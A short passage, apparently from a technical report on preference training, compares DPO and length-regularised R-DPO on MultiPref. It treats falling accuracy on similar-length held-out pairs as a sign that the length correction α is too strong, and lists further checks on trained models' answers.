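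A drop in accuracy on held-out pairs of similar length is another useful warning sign, because a length correction should hardly affect these pairs. On MultiPref, this accuracy was 52.1% for DPO and 51.7% for R-DPO at α = 0.005, but it fell to 46.7% at α = 0.02, which is worse than guessing. The remaining checks measure how often the trained models use markdown, how confident they sound, and how many factual questions they get right, so they need answers written by those models. α also needs a new estimate if the source of the labels, the typical answer length, or β changes.
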